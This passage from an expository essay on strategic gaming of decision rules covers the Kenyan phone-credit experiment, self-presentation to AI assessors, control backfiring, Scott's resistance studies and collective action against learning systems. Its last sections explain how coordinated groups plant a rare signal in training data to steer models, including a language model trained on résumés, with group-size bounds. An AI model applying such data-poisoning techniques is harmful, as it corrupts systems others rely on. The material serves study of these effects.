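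Perfect accuracy at 70 also depends on everyone paying the same price for points. If half the applicants could buy them at half price, and so gain up to 20, a threshold of 70 would admit 50 unqualified people from the group with cheaper coaching. A threshold of 80 would keep them out but reject 50 qualified people from the other group. Any threshold between the two would also produce 50 mistakes, and any outside that range would produce more. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) credits Frankel and Kartik with the general result that hidden differences in the cost of gaming muddle the relation between people's observed behaviour and their underlying characteristics.

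Differences in cost can also help the decision-maker. Suppose that qualified applicants pay the original price and unqualified ones pay double, perhaps because exam tricks are easier to learn for people who know the subject. Unqualified applicants can then gain only five points. A threshold of 65 separates the two groups perfectly, and qualified applicants spend a quarter of what they would at 70. Economists call this signalling, after Michael Spence's 1973 work. Björkegren and colleagues found in simulations that gaming makes predictions better under some conditions.

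### Gaming and improvement

If the coaching taught the subject as well as the tricks, the college should set the threshold at 60 rather than 70. Applicants between 50 and 60 who bought enough coaching to pass would become qualified by doing so, and the college would admit 500 students, all of them qualified. Raising the threshold to 70 would remove the reason for 100 of them to learn, and the college would lose them.

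The two cases differ in what happens to an applicant's course performance (y) when the applicant changes their score (x). The college can't tell the cases apart using records from before the policy or the scores applicants report afterwards, because these are the same in both. A correlation among people who had no reason to change their scores doesn't show what changing a score would cause. To find out, the college would have to run an experiment, such as offering coaching to a random half of its weaker applicants and comparing how the two halves do in their courses.

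*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) describes a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and announces that the number of questions they ask will count towards their grade. Students then have a reason to ask questions that get in the way of learning. Interest in the subject had presumably produced both the questions and the learning, but the teacher rewarded only the questions. Manheim recommends working out how a measure brings about the goal before rewarding it.

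Some behaviour is plainly gaming. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in Indonesia in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey, though hiding a television does not make a household poorer. They also cite Camacho and Conover, who found that once local officials in Colombia knew the formula for a welfare programme, manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. Credit scoring is less clear. An applicant who opens a new card to raise her score is as risky as before, but one who pays off a debt may have become a safer borrower.

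A common precaution is to use only features that seem to cause the outcome. Björkegren and colleagues object that this treats the remaining features as impossible to manipulate, when people can manipulate most behaviour with some effort or expense. Their own method, however, leaves out features that affect the outcome and treats every change as gaming. A lender that used it would give less weight to debt repayment, even though it should want borrowers to repay their debts.

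### Phone habits in Kenya

Few experiments have tested this on real people. Björkegren and colleagues ran one on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, working with the Busara Center for Behavioral Economics. At the time, 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan from an app, and such apps often set credit limits based on how customers use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so their app paid people for appearing to have a certain characteristic, such as a high income.

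In some weeks the app only recorded what people did. In others it paid them to change a single habit, for example 3 Kenyan shillings for each text sent. These payments revealed how costly each habit was to change. The researchers assumed a linear rule, which pays β for each unit of a behaviour, and a cost that grows with the square of the change:

payment − cost = βx′ − (c/2)(x′ − x)²

A person benefits from changing a habit until the effort of one more unit equals the reward for it, which gives x′ = x + β/c. Unlike the college's applicants, everyone changes a little, and they change most where c is small. Participants sent about 25 more texts a week for each cent paid per text, but a cent for each person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times easier to change their behaviour than someone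 at the 10th.

In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to anyone it classified as, say, a high earner. Some participants faced a standard rule, fitted to behaviour in the unpaid weeks. Others faced a robust rule, which the researchers had chosen to fit best after people responded to it. High earners make more calls and send fewer texts, and the standard rule used both patterns. The robust rule kept most of the weight on outgoing calls but cut the weight on outgoing texts by nearly three quarters. The researchers also varied how much they disclosed. Some participants saw the rule's exact weights and a calculator, while others learned only what they were supposed to resemble.

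| Average error in dollars, over income, intelligence and phone activity | Rule hidden | Rule revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 4.00 | 4.93 |
| Robust rule | 3.80 | 4.31 |

In the experiment, revealing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. When the robust rule was revealed, it did only 8% worse than the hidden standard rule, but 13% worse than when it was hidden itself. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, a revised account of the experiment, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) put the increase in error from disclosure at 23% for the standard rule and 9.3% for the robust one. They estimate that the robust rule removes 59% of the increase, with a standard error of nearly 19 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to almost all.

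The experiment is better evidence about gaming than about prediction. Phone habits explained only about 2% of the variation in income, so the income rule had little accuracy to lose. People who saw the rule made about 12 more calls a week and sent 16 fewer texts, which raised their scores. People who did not see it made 7 fewer calls and sent 14 more texts, which lowered their scores. But none of these four averages is statistically distinguishable from zero.

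### What people assume an AI rewards

The Kenyan participants who could not see the rule had to guess it. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) examines what people guess when they know only that an AI will assess them. Across 12 studies with 13,342 participants, people presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive to an AI than to a human.

In one of these studies, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college, which told them at random that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. On a seven-point scale, those told to expect an AI rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82). They also believed much more strongly that their assessor would put analytical qualities first (5.79 against 4.19).

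Another study asked 1,789 people to rank eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them, and told them truthfully that the ranking would decide whether they joined a research pool. The ranks of the analytical attributes add up to 18 for someone who favours neither kind, and to less for someone who puts analytical ones first. The median was 18 when the assessor was a human and 16 when it was an algorithm. The tendency to rank analytical attributes higher for an algorithm was reliable but small.

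To test whether beliefs about AI caused the effect, Goergen and colleagues asked some participants in a later study to write down why an algorithm might be good at the opposite of what they expected. The median for this group was 20, the same as for people assessed by a human, compared with 18 for those who faced the algorithm without the writing task. When the instructions in another study mentioned emotion and intuition, people presented themselves as slightly more intuitive to the algorithm than to a human. Telling applicants that an AI would do the early screening and a human would make the final decision reduced the effect but did not remove it.

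Most participants came from an online research panel, and many only imagined applying. The closest test of real hiring used two advertisements for an event planner on the freelancing site Upwork. Of the 278 applicants, those whose advertisement mentioned an AI assessor rated themselves 4.41 out of 7 on average for being analytical, compared with 4.02 for those whose advertisement mentioned a human recruiter. The researchers could not guarantee that applicants were randomly assigned to the two advertisements.

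Goergen and colleagues found that people described themselves as more analytical to an AI assessor than to a human one, which could change who gets a job. Participants described themselves once to each, at least four days apart, and the researchers supposed that an employer would hire anyone scoring above 6 out of 7 for an analytical approach. On that basis, 27% of participants would get the job only if an AI assessed them. The cut-off was illustrative, although others gave similar patterns, and some people might have crossed it anyway between the two occasions. Another group, who described themselves with no assessor, averaged 5.42, compared with 5.60 for a human assessor and 5.85 for an AI. The descriptions given to the AI were therefore furthest from how people describe themselves when nothing depends on it.

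The best-response formula assumes that people know f. These applicants responded to an f they had imagined, and they would have hidden their intuitiveness from an employer looking for intuitive people.

### Anticipating the response

The robust rule in Kenya worked partly because it was simple. With a linear rule and a quadratic cost, the designer can write a formula for everyone's response and choose the weights accordingly. There is no such formula for a neural network. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026) explain in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* that the best response usually jumps. An applicant just within reach of acceptance moves all the way to the boundary, while one just out of reach doesn't move. Gradient-based training can't handle such a jump directly.

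Geary and colleagues restate the applicant's problem as finding the cheapest change that leads to acceptance, subject to a limit on cost, so that a computer can solve it approximately using gradients. In their 2025 paper, they tried this on a public data set about borrowers in financial distress. A small neural network trained in the ordinary way was right 73.6% of the time when nobody gamed it and 50% of the time when simulated borrowers did. Training the network to expect gaming raised its accuracy with gaming by about 4 points, to 54.3%, but lowered its accuracy without gaming by about 11 points, to 62.5%.

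### Secrecy

Many companies keep their rules secret and retrain them when they stop working. In an experiment in Kenya, a hidden standard rule was more accurate than a revealed robust one, so secrecy protected accuracy for a time. But the researchers counted hidden weeks only until a participant had seen the rule for the same characteristic. Secrecy may protect a real lending app less, because borrowers who use it for years can tell each other what they learn about its rule.

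People may also act on last year's rule. Suppose the college secretly raises its threshold from 60 to 70, and applicants remember the old one. Those between 50 and 60 pay to reach 60, and the college rejects them. Those between 60 and 70 think they are already safe, so they buy nothing and are rejected too. The college turns away 100 qualified people it would have admitted if it had published the threshold, and 100 others waste their money.

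Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, proved that keeping a rule secret can greatly increase the decision-maker's mistakes. In their model, people respond to a weighted average of past rules, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one after it. Secrecy can multiply mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), or ten if γ is 0.9, compared with publishing the current rule. In other conditions the multiplier is the number of different people who can make themselves look the same. Someone who misjudges the rule may disguise herself for no benefit, and the decision-maker, who sees only the disguise, learns less about which applicants are qualified.

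These are worst cases, in which an opponent picks the order of applicants to cause as many mistakes as possible. They show that secrecy can backfire, but not how often it does. Secrecy also has drawbacks outside the model. Manheim warns that secret measures seem unfair and undermine trust. The European Union's data protection law requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions about them, which limits how far a lender there can rely on secrecy.

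### Random rules

A decision-maker can also choose the rule at random. In *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) distinguish between letting people see the chosen rule before they respond and telling them only the odds. Earlier work by Ahmadi and colleagues had shown that it is better to let people see the rule. If they know only the odds, the number of mistakes the decision-maker makes beyond those of the best fixed rule can grow in proportion to the number of applicants.

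In the method that Hutton and colleagues propose, the decision-maker sometimes announces that it will accept the next applicant whatever her features. She then has no reason to disguise them, so the decision-maker sees her real features and can discard every candidate rule that would have judged her wrongly. The drawback is that it occasionally accepts an unqualified applicant.

This helps only for a while. Let T be the number of applicants, Δ the largest number of other profiles that anyone can imitate, and d the number of mistakes that even the best learner might have to make if nobody gamed. Hutton and colleagues proved that in the worst case the number of mistakes is at least of the order of

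the smaller of √(Td) and dΔ

If d = 5 and Δ = 20, a learner that never randomises faces about 100 mistakes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Randomising could halve this over 500 applicants, since √(5 × 500) = 50, but the advantage disappears by 2,000 applicants.

The bounds count mistakes but not what applicants spend, which a secret draw can reduce. Suppose the college says that it will toss a coin after the test to choose between thresholds of 60 and 70. Reaching 60 now brings only half a chance of a place, so applicants will pay for at most five points to get there. Those already scoring between 60 and 70 will also pay for at most five points, to reach 70 and be certain of a place. The college makes 50 mistakes on average, as it would with a fixed threshold of 65, but total spending on coaching falls from the value of 50 places to the value of 25. However, half of the mistakes are now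 rejections of qualified people who lost the toss.

### Gamers who are not fully rational

All these calculations replace a person who never adapts with one who adapts perfectly, who knows what it takes to gain each point and gains exactly as many as are worth it. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Rational Illusion* that this model of people is also inaccurate. They draw on prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from experiments on how people choose. According to the theory, people judge results against a personal reference point (such as what they expected to get), mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, and give small probabilities too much weight.

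A designer who expects perfect gaming can therefore err in two directions. Lv and colleagues use *over-defence* for a rule that guards against gaming that does not happen. If half of the qualified applicants between 60 and 70 can't bring themselves to pay for coaching, the college's threshold of 70 rejects 50 people whom a threshold of 60 would have admitted. *Under-defence* occurs when a rule guards against less gaming than happens. If applicants want a place so badly that they will pay for enough coaching to gain 15 points, the same threshold admits everyone who would have scored at least 55 without it, including 50 who are unqualified.

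The remedy proposed by Lv and colleagues keeps the Stackelberg game but adds loss aversion, reference points and distorted probabilities to the formula for the applicant's response. They train the classifier against this revised formula and report that the classifier performs well on synthetic and real data sets across a range of assumed behaviour.

The theory does not settle which error a designer will make. Lv and colleagues use loss aversion to explain both why people game too little, since they give more weight to what they would lose by gaming than to what they would gain, and why they game too much, since they dread rejection. Either could be true of a particular group of applicants, and the designer would have to observe them to find out. Adding psychology to the model also adds quantities to estimate, none of which are in old loan records.

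The Kenyan experiment suggests that a rough model of gaming can still be useful. The researchers' cost estimates implied that, once both rules were public, the robust rule would beat the standard one by $0.83 on income and by $0.49 over all three characteristics. The actual margins were $0.21 and $0.62. Both predictions were quite inaccurate, but the rule based on them still did better than the one designed as if people would not respond.

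But Björkegren and colleagues had spent weeks paying people to change their habits in order to measure those costs, which few lenders could do. As a cheaper substitute, they asked 177 people, including academics, research assistants and American crowd workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The costs implied by these predictions correlated at 0.75 with the measured ones, so the respondents knew fairly well which habits were easiest to change. However, they underestimated the costs, so a lender that relied on their figures would defend against more gaming than its customers would attempt.

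## People who withdraw cooperation when they are controlled

The college applicants who bought coaching changed their behaviour in response to the threshold, though they wanted a place just as much wherever it was set. But organisations also depend on effort that no rule requires, and people may stop giving it once someone tries to enforce it. An optimiser that treats their willingness as fixed will overestimate how well control works.

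### A minimum that lowers effort

Suppose 70% of a firm's workers give 30 units of effort when left alone and the other 30% give none, for an average of 21. A planner can enforce a minimum of 10. If the workers' willingness is fixed, the idle workers rise to 10, the others stay at 30, and the average rises to 24. But if the willing workers resent the minimum, or take it as a sign of how much the firm wants, and drop to 15, the average falls to 13.5.

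| | Willing workers (70%) | Unwilling workers (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 30 | 0 | 21 |
| Minimum of 10, as forecast | 30 | 10 | 24 |
| Minimum of 10, if the willing drop to 15 | 15 | 10 | 13.5 |

Let s be the share of willing workers, w their effort when free, w′ their effort under control, and m the minimum. If the unwilling do only what they have to, control raises output when

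s(w − w′) < (1 − s)m

Here the right-hand side is 3, so the minimum benefits the planner only if willing workers cut their effort by less than about 4.3 units each. The planner knows every quantity in the formula except w′, because nobody has yet worked under a minimum.

Refitting the model afterwards may make matters worse. In the new records, the willing workers give 15. If the planner assumes they would also give 15 without the minimum, it predicts that removing the minimum would reduce the average to 10.5 (70% of 15), so it keeps the minimum. The forecast of 13.5 then comes true every month. The policy is performatively stable, but it yields 7.5 units less than having no minimum did.

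A much higher minimum avoids the problem. If the minimum is 22, the average can't fall below 22 as long as nobody quits, even if every willing worker does only the minimum. The danger comes from minimums well below what people already give.

*Psychological reactance* may explain why people react this way. Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people who lose a freedom, or feel that someone is threatening it, want to restore it and find the forbidden option more attractive. Mazis, Settle and Leslie (1973) looked for this effect after the county around Miami banned phosphate detergents. Shoppers there gave the detergents higher ratings for effectiveness than shoppers in Tampa, where they were still on sale. The result matches Brehm's prediction, though the two cities may have differed in other ways.

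### The hidden costs of control

The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested the effort problem in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), using students in Zurich who played for money in pairs. One player, the agent, had 120 points and could give any number of them to the other, the principal, who received two points for each one given. Before the agent chose, the principal decided whether to impose a minimum. A selfish agent would give nothing without a minimum and exactly the minimum with one, so a principal who expected selfishness would always impose one.

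Agents stated what they would give in both cases before they learned what the principal had decided. Separate groups faced minimums of 5, 10 and 20.

| Minimum available | Average gift when free | Average gift when controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 |

Imposing a minimum of 5 halved the average gift, and a minimum of 10 still reduced it. A minimum of 20 was bound to raise it, because agents in that group who were free to choose gave less than 20 on average.

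Most agents who gave less under control said they saw it as a sign of distrust and a limit on their choice. Falk and Kosfeld also ran a version in which the experimenters, rather than the principal, set the minimum of 10. Agents gave more in this version than when a principal had chosen the same minimum, so much of the drop in giving seems to come from what agents infer about the person who imposes it.

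Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the two low-minimum treatments four times, with 476 people. They again found that some people gave less when controlled. But the loss was usually too small to make control significantly counterproductive, because the minimum also raised the gifts of people who would have given little. The evidence that control makes some people give less is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduces giving overall. Other experimenters have found a milder reaction when a minimum applies to everyone or protects something the principal already owns.

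These games are short, and the players are strangers. A real employer can dismiss people, which strengthens control. But a real employer also needs many kinds of effort that no contract can list, so resentful workers have more to withhold.

### A fine for late parents

The best-known field evidence comes from ten private day-care centres in the Israeli city of Haifa. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with the children when parents came late. The contract did not mention a penalty. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, recorded late pick-ups for 20 weeks in 1998. At the start of week 5, six randomly selected centres began to charge 10 shekels (just under $3) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. At the start of week 17, the centres dropped the fine without explanation.

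| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness climbed for three or four weeks after the fine began, then levelled off. It did not fall when the fine ended.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two main explanations and said that their data could not refute either. In the first, parents are entirely selfish. They do not know whether the manager would expel a child or only ever charge a fee, so they limit their lateness to avoid finding out. When she announces a small fine, they learn that she would do nothing harsher. The extra time is worth more to them than 10 shekels, so they come late as often as they like. After the fine is cancelled, they still know that she is lenient.

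The second explanation concerns social norms. Before the fine, parents may have seen the teacher's wait as a kindness that they should not abuse. Once it had a price, they felt free to buy as much of it as they wanted. This explains the rise in lateness, but it also implies that parents would become more considerate again when the fine was removed. They did not, so Gneezy and Rustichini had to add a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity." They found some support in a separate experiment where people answered 50 questions from an intelligence test. People who were promised a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than people who were told nothing about payment by results.

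Only the second explanation involves a loss of willingness. In the first, parents' preferences stay the same and the fine changes what they expect, much as a new monetary policy does in the Lucas critique. A planner who wanted to undo the damage would need to know which explanation is right. A credible threat of expulsion could make parents punctual again if they have learned that the manager is harmless, but it would not bring back their consideration for the teacher if they have stopped thinking of lateness as an imposition.

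In a passage reproduced by Econlib, Ariel Rubinstein used the study to illustrate his complaint that behavioural economists accept "intuitive and 'sexy' results" too easily. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) reported a follow-up in ten centres, with some changes that Rubinstein had suggested. Lateness rose again in the six centres with the fine, and this time it rose further after they removed the fine. Records for each family showed that the increase was largest among families who had already been late most often. This fits the first explanation fairly well, since parents who were already testing the manager's patience had the most to gain from learning that she was mild.

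Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, found the opposite in online surveys that described a day-care centre and asked people what they would do. Respondents expected to be late less often when there was a fine and to return to their earlier behaviour when it ended. They showed very little sign that the fine had weakened their social motives. In a second survey, about declaring income for tax, fines also reduced cheating. But people who imagine a fine may report what they think fines do, and Metcalf and colleagues acknowledge that a survey is not a field experiment.

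### A fine that worked

Asnières-sur-Seine, a French town near Paris, tried a similar penalty on real parents. The town runs 32 after-school centres that close at half past six. In *La construction d'une sanction*, Deschamps and Pénin (2014) estimate that late pick-ups fell by about 40%, from 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013, the first year of the fine.

The town's fine differed from Haifa's in several ways. The town charged for each quarter of an hour, from €1 for the poorest families to €10 for the richest, so an hour's delay could cost €40. If a couple had two children and both parents worked full-time on the minimum wage, they would pay €12 for an hour's delay, more than either parent earned in an hour. The town warned that it might exclude the children of parents who kept coming late, but didn't say exactly when it would do so. A working group that included parents and staff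 had spent a year designing the scheme, and the town justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff rather than the cost to the town.

Deschamps and Pénin credit all of these features, but the town introduced them together, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. Under Gneezy and Rustichini's first explanation, the threat of exclusion would matter most. The town never carried out the threat, but it kept parents from concluding that a fine was the worst penalty they faced.

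The French evidence is also weaker than the Israeli evidence. There was no comparison group, and the total for 2012 is an extrapolation from the 11 centres that had kept complete records. In those centres, late pick-ups between January and May fell from 271 to 157, but three of the 11 had more than the year before. The average delay fell only slightly, from 14 minutes before the fine to 12.9 after it. However, managers had less reason to record every late parent before the fine, so the true fall in late pick-ups may have been larger.

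### When control backfires

Across these results, control is most likely to backfire where people already give far more than the rule demands, and where the person imposing the rule could have trusted them instead. A small penalty adds a further risk if it replaces a vague penalty that people feared. In Haifa, the fine was small and removed parents' uncertainty about what the manager might do.

Control is safer when most people give little to start with, when the required level is high, or when those affected think the rule is fair. It can also work where the norm of cooperation is strong. In Asnières, parents were late for only about 0.6% of pick-ups before the fine, and the fine still reduced lateness. If the fine also offended punctual parents, too few of them started coming late to offset the improvement.

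As with the college's coaching, an optimiser would need an experiment to find out which case applies, but the experiment in Haifa left parents less punctual than before.

### Knowledge that the plan leaves out

People also supply knowledge that no plan contains. The American political scientist James C. Scott argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that governments use simplified descriptions of people to administer them, and then depend on what those descriptions leave out.

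A government can't tax or conscript people it can't find and count. Scott used the word *legibility* for how easily officials can do this from a distance. Fixed surnames, standard measures and land registers make a population more legible. Suppose one family in a village plants a field, others graze animals on the stubble, and anyone may gather fallen fruit. A land register with room for one owner per field records only the first family's name. The omission does little harm if officials only want to send a tax bill, but it does more if they reorganise the village to match the register.

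Officials also lack what Scott called *metis*, a Greek word for cunning that he used to mean practical skill learned in a particular place. One of his examples is the advice to plant maize when the oak leaves are as big as a squirrel's ear. Unlike a fixed planting date, this advice adjusts to the local spring, which comes early in some years and late in others.

Scott describes what happened when planners in Tanzania discarded such knowledge in the 1970s. Most rural Tanzanians lived in scattered homesteads, and many farmed several small plots, each with a mix of crops suited to its soil and rainfall. President Julius Nyerere wanted them to live in villages, where the state could provide schools, clinics and clean water, and where they would farm partly in common. Too few people moved voluntarily, so in late 1973 he made the move compulsory. Over the next few years officials relocated at least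 five million people, and in some places burned their old houses to stop them from returning.

Officials often put the new villages along main roads, where lorries and inspectors could reach them. Many farmers ended up far from water, firewood and their own fields. Those who had to farm unfamiliar land could no longer use much of what they knew about their old plots. Farmers saved their labour for their private fields and did as little as possible on the communal ones. Harvests fell and the country had to import large amounts of food, although a severe drought was partly to blame.

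In the terms of the tax example, the planners had a wrong model of people, because they assumed that farmers would be as skilled and hard-working wherever the state put them. The objective was also partly at fault, because officials had strong reason to report how many people they had moved, which is a poor proxy for how well those people could live.

Scott thought the scheme did much less damage than it would have if everyone had obeyed. The Tanzanian state was fairly weak and unwilling to use violence on Stalin's scale, and farmers slipped away, smuggled crops and worked slowly. Their resistance made the plan's forecasts wrong, but it also preserved some of the old farming.

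### Working to rule

The clearest illustration of Scott's argument is the *work-to-rule*, a protest in which employees do exactly what the rules require and nothing more. He wrote that Paris taxi drivers with a grievance sometimes obey every rule in the traffic code, which brings the city's traffic to a standstill. During a long dispute with Caterpillar, the American maker of construction machinery, workers went back to the procedures its engineers had specified, knowing that these were slower than the methods they had worked out themselves.

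In a work-to-rule, workers follow the official rules exactly, and output falls because the rules leave out some of what the work needs. Production records do not show this gap, because they list the official procedure beside output that workers achieved by departing from it. An optimiser fitted to those records will attribute the output to the procedure. It may then treat departures as errors and recommend stricter enforcement, which would lower output as a work-to-rule does, even if no one were protesting.

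### Quiet evasion

A work-to-rule requires people to act together, but Scott was just as interested in resistance that needs no coordination. For *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), he lived in a rice-growing village in the Malaysian state of Kedah and recorded what he called everyday resistance, such as working slowly, pretending not to understand, pilfering, and agreeing to an order without carrying it out. It suits people for whom an open quarrel with a landlord or an official is too risky.

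Farmers' targets included the Islamic tithe, whose collection the state had taken over. They resented sending a tenth of their rice to the provincial capital when little of it came back to the village poor. Without marching or petitioning, they registered less land than they planted, delivered less rice than they owed even on the registered land, and handed over damp rice mixed with chaff. Scott estimated that the state received less than a fifth of what it was legally owed.

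This kind of resistance also damages the planner's data. The tithe office's records would have shown small farms and poor harvests, and a model fitted to them would describe only what farmers were prepared to declare. Officials can see a riot and respond to it, but they may blame a grain shortfall on bad weather or laziness. Both mistakes encourage officials to impose more control, which gives farmers more to evade.

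### Plans that succeeded

The political scientist David Laitin called Scott's *Seeing Like a State* magisterial, but complained that its evidence was selective and that Scott had made little effort to consider evidence that contradicted his thesis. An author who can draw on every country and period will always find enough disasters to support a thesis like Scott's. Such a collection shows how plans fail but not how often, and readers need to know both to decide whether to trust a new plan.

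Standardisation has also brought large gains. Public health workers eradicated smallpox in the 1970s with a standard vaccine and systematic records of outbreaks. Common weights and measures let buyers compare prices between towns. Scott himself described how French lords used the lack of a common measure to collect rent in ever larger baskets. In the Malaysian village he studied, a state irrigation scheme let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. Most households' incomes rose, although combine harvesters later took work from the poorest.

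Scott's thesis was narrower than some of his admirers suggest. He blamed the worst disasters on a combination of four things: a simplified administrative picture of society, excessive confidence in scientific planning, a government willing to use force, and a population too weak to resist. A vaccination campaign in a democracy has only the first and perhaps the second. This answers the charge that he condemned all planning. Laitin's point about selection still applies, though, because Scott did not count the plans that met all four conditions and turned out well.

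The political philosopher Russell Hardin disagreed, and thought collective farming failed because people had too little incentive to work on it rather than because local knowledge was neglected. If he was right, an ordinary economic model with selfish farmers would have predicted the failure without accounting for local knowledge or resentment.

China's rural reforms are a partial test. After 1978, the country broke up its collective farms and let households keep what they grew beyond a quota. Justin Yifu Lin, in *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China* (1992), attributed almost half of the growth in crop output between 1978 and 1984 to this change. Hardin's explanation fits well, because the same people on much the same land produced more once they had a reason to. But the reform also let each household decide how to work its own plot, so it restored the use of local knowledge along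 with the incentive.

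## Organised resistance to automated decisions

Malaysian farmers could hide rice from the tithe collector without consulting their neighbours, but other kinds of resistance work only if people agree on them first. Suppose a ride-hailing app raises its prices at an airport when 60 or fewer drivers are waiting with the app switched on, and 80 are waiting. If one driver switches off, 79 remain, so the price stays the same and he misses his next fare. If 20 switch off together, the price rises, and those who switch back on before it falls again get better-paid rides.

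*Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (2020) models drivers who do this, with the same threshold of 60. An optimiser that considers drivers one at a time would correctly calculate that none of them gains by switching off alone, and would predict that none will. Its records would be consistent with that prediction until the first evening when 20 drivers agreed to switch off together.

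### Steering a model through its training data

Groups can also act on the data that a model learns from. Learning algorithms usually assume that records are independent, and one person's record hardly matters among 100,000. *Online Algorithmic Recourse by Collective Action* (2024) shows how coordination breaks this assumption, using a classifier that puts each person in the class whose average member is most like them. A rejected applicant can change her own features to cross the boundary between classes, but if other people change theirs, the class averages move and so does the boundary. In simple experiments, this could help her more than any change to her own record.

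Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how large such a group has to be. They describe their theory as a reversal of strategic classification, because here it is the users who anticipate what the firm will do. A share α of users follows a common plan for changing its data, everyone else carries on as before, and the firm trains on the mixture:

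training data = α × (members' altered data) + (1 − α) × (ordinary data)

One plan is to *plant a signal*. Members add a harmless mark to their data, such as an unusual dash in a résumé, and attach the label they want the model to associate with it. The plan succeeds for a person if the trained model gives her that label once she adds the mark. Hardt and colleagues proved that the share of people for whom it succeeds, S(α), is at least

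S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × Δ × ξ − ε/(1 − ε)

ξ is the share of ordinary users whose data already carry the mark. Δ measures how strongly the ordinary data favour another label for people with the mark. It is the largest gap between the probability of the most likely label and that of the wanted label, so it ranges from 0, when the wanted label is already the most likely, to at most 1. The last term allows for imperfect training. In that term, ε is how far the training data would have to change for the firm's model to be the best possible fit to them.

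Suppose a platform has 100,000 freelancers and sends well-paid jobs to those its model labels as senior. A group of 500 put the dash in their profiles and list themselves as senior. The group's share of freelancers, α, is 0.005, so (1 − α)/α is 199. About one ordinary profile in 10,000 already contains the dash, so ξ is 0.0001. In the worst case Δ is 1, and if the firm trains its model perfectly, ε is 0. The success rate is then at least 1 − 199 × 0.0001, or 98%.

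### Why rare signals work

The 500 members are a tiny minority on the platform, but only about ten other profiles contain the dash, so a model that fits the data well has to treat it as a sign of seniority. If the group had chosen a word that 1,000 other freelancers already used, those freelancers could outweigh the members, and the formula would give no guarantee.

Rearranging the formula gives a group size that is certain to be enough for a target success rate. For 90% success, with Δ at 1 and perfect training, the sizes are:

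| Ordinary users who already have the mark | Sufficient share of users | Members needed out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 990 |
| 1 in 100 | 9.1% | 9,091 |
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 50,000 |

The formula also implies that better training makes the firm easier to steer. With ε at 0.05, the guarantee for the 500 freelancers falls from 98% to about 93%, because a poorly fitted model may not learn the association.

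Members may be unable to change their labels, for instance if the platform's staff decide who counts as senior. Then only members who already have the wanted label add the dash, and success depends on p, the lowest chance, across all sets of features, that a person with those features has that label. If p is 0.1, the guaranteed success rate for the same 500 members and perfect training is 82%. If p is 0.01, there is no guarantee, because the rest of a profile may indicate another label so strongly that adding the dash does not change the prediction.

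A group may instead want the model to ignore a feature, such as the length of a video. This is harder unless the feature already matters little. If knowing the length shifts the probability of a label by one percentage point on average, about a sixth of users would be enough to guarantee that the model ignores it 90% of the time. Members also need to know what ordinary data look like, which they can estimate by pooling their own records.

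### Tests on résumés

Hardt and colleagues tested signal planting on 29,783 résumés from a freelancing platform. They trained a language model more than 2,000 times to tag each résumé with up to ten computing skills. In each run, they chose some of the 25,000 training résumés at random to stand for the group, and inserted a rare dash after every twentieth word in those résumés. They then added the dash to all the test résumés and counted how many received the tag the group wanted.

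When the group could change both text and tags, it steered the model with fewer than 125 résumés, or 0.5% of the training set. When it could change only the text of résumés that already had the target tag, it needed about a tenth of them, which was 1% to 5% of the whole set, depending on how common the tag was. In that case, the model included the target tag among its predictions but did not reliably rank it first. Training the model for longer made the group more successful, as the formula implies. The spacing of the dashes made little difference.

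No freelancers took part, so the tests show what a group could do if all its members followed the plan. *Sync or Sink* (2025) examines what happens when they don't. In some of its experiments, poor coordination cut the success rate from 100% to just under 60%. A real group would also have to plan without seeing the rest of the platform's data. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) addresses this problem with guarantees that members can calculate from their own data.

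Several groups may also try to steer the same model. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) began testing this on text classifiers and recommender systems. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) gives bounds on each group's success, which depend on the groups' sizes and how well their goals agree. A group can compute its bound with only partial knowledge of the others. The bounds held for classifiers trained on synthetic data and on US Census data.

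### Free riding

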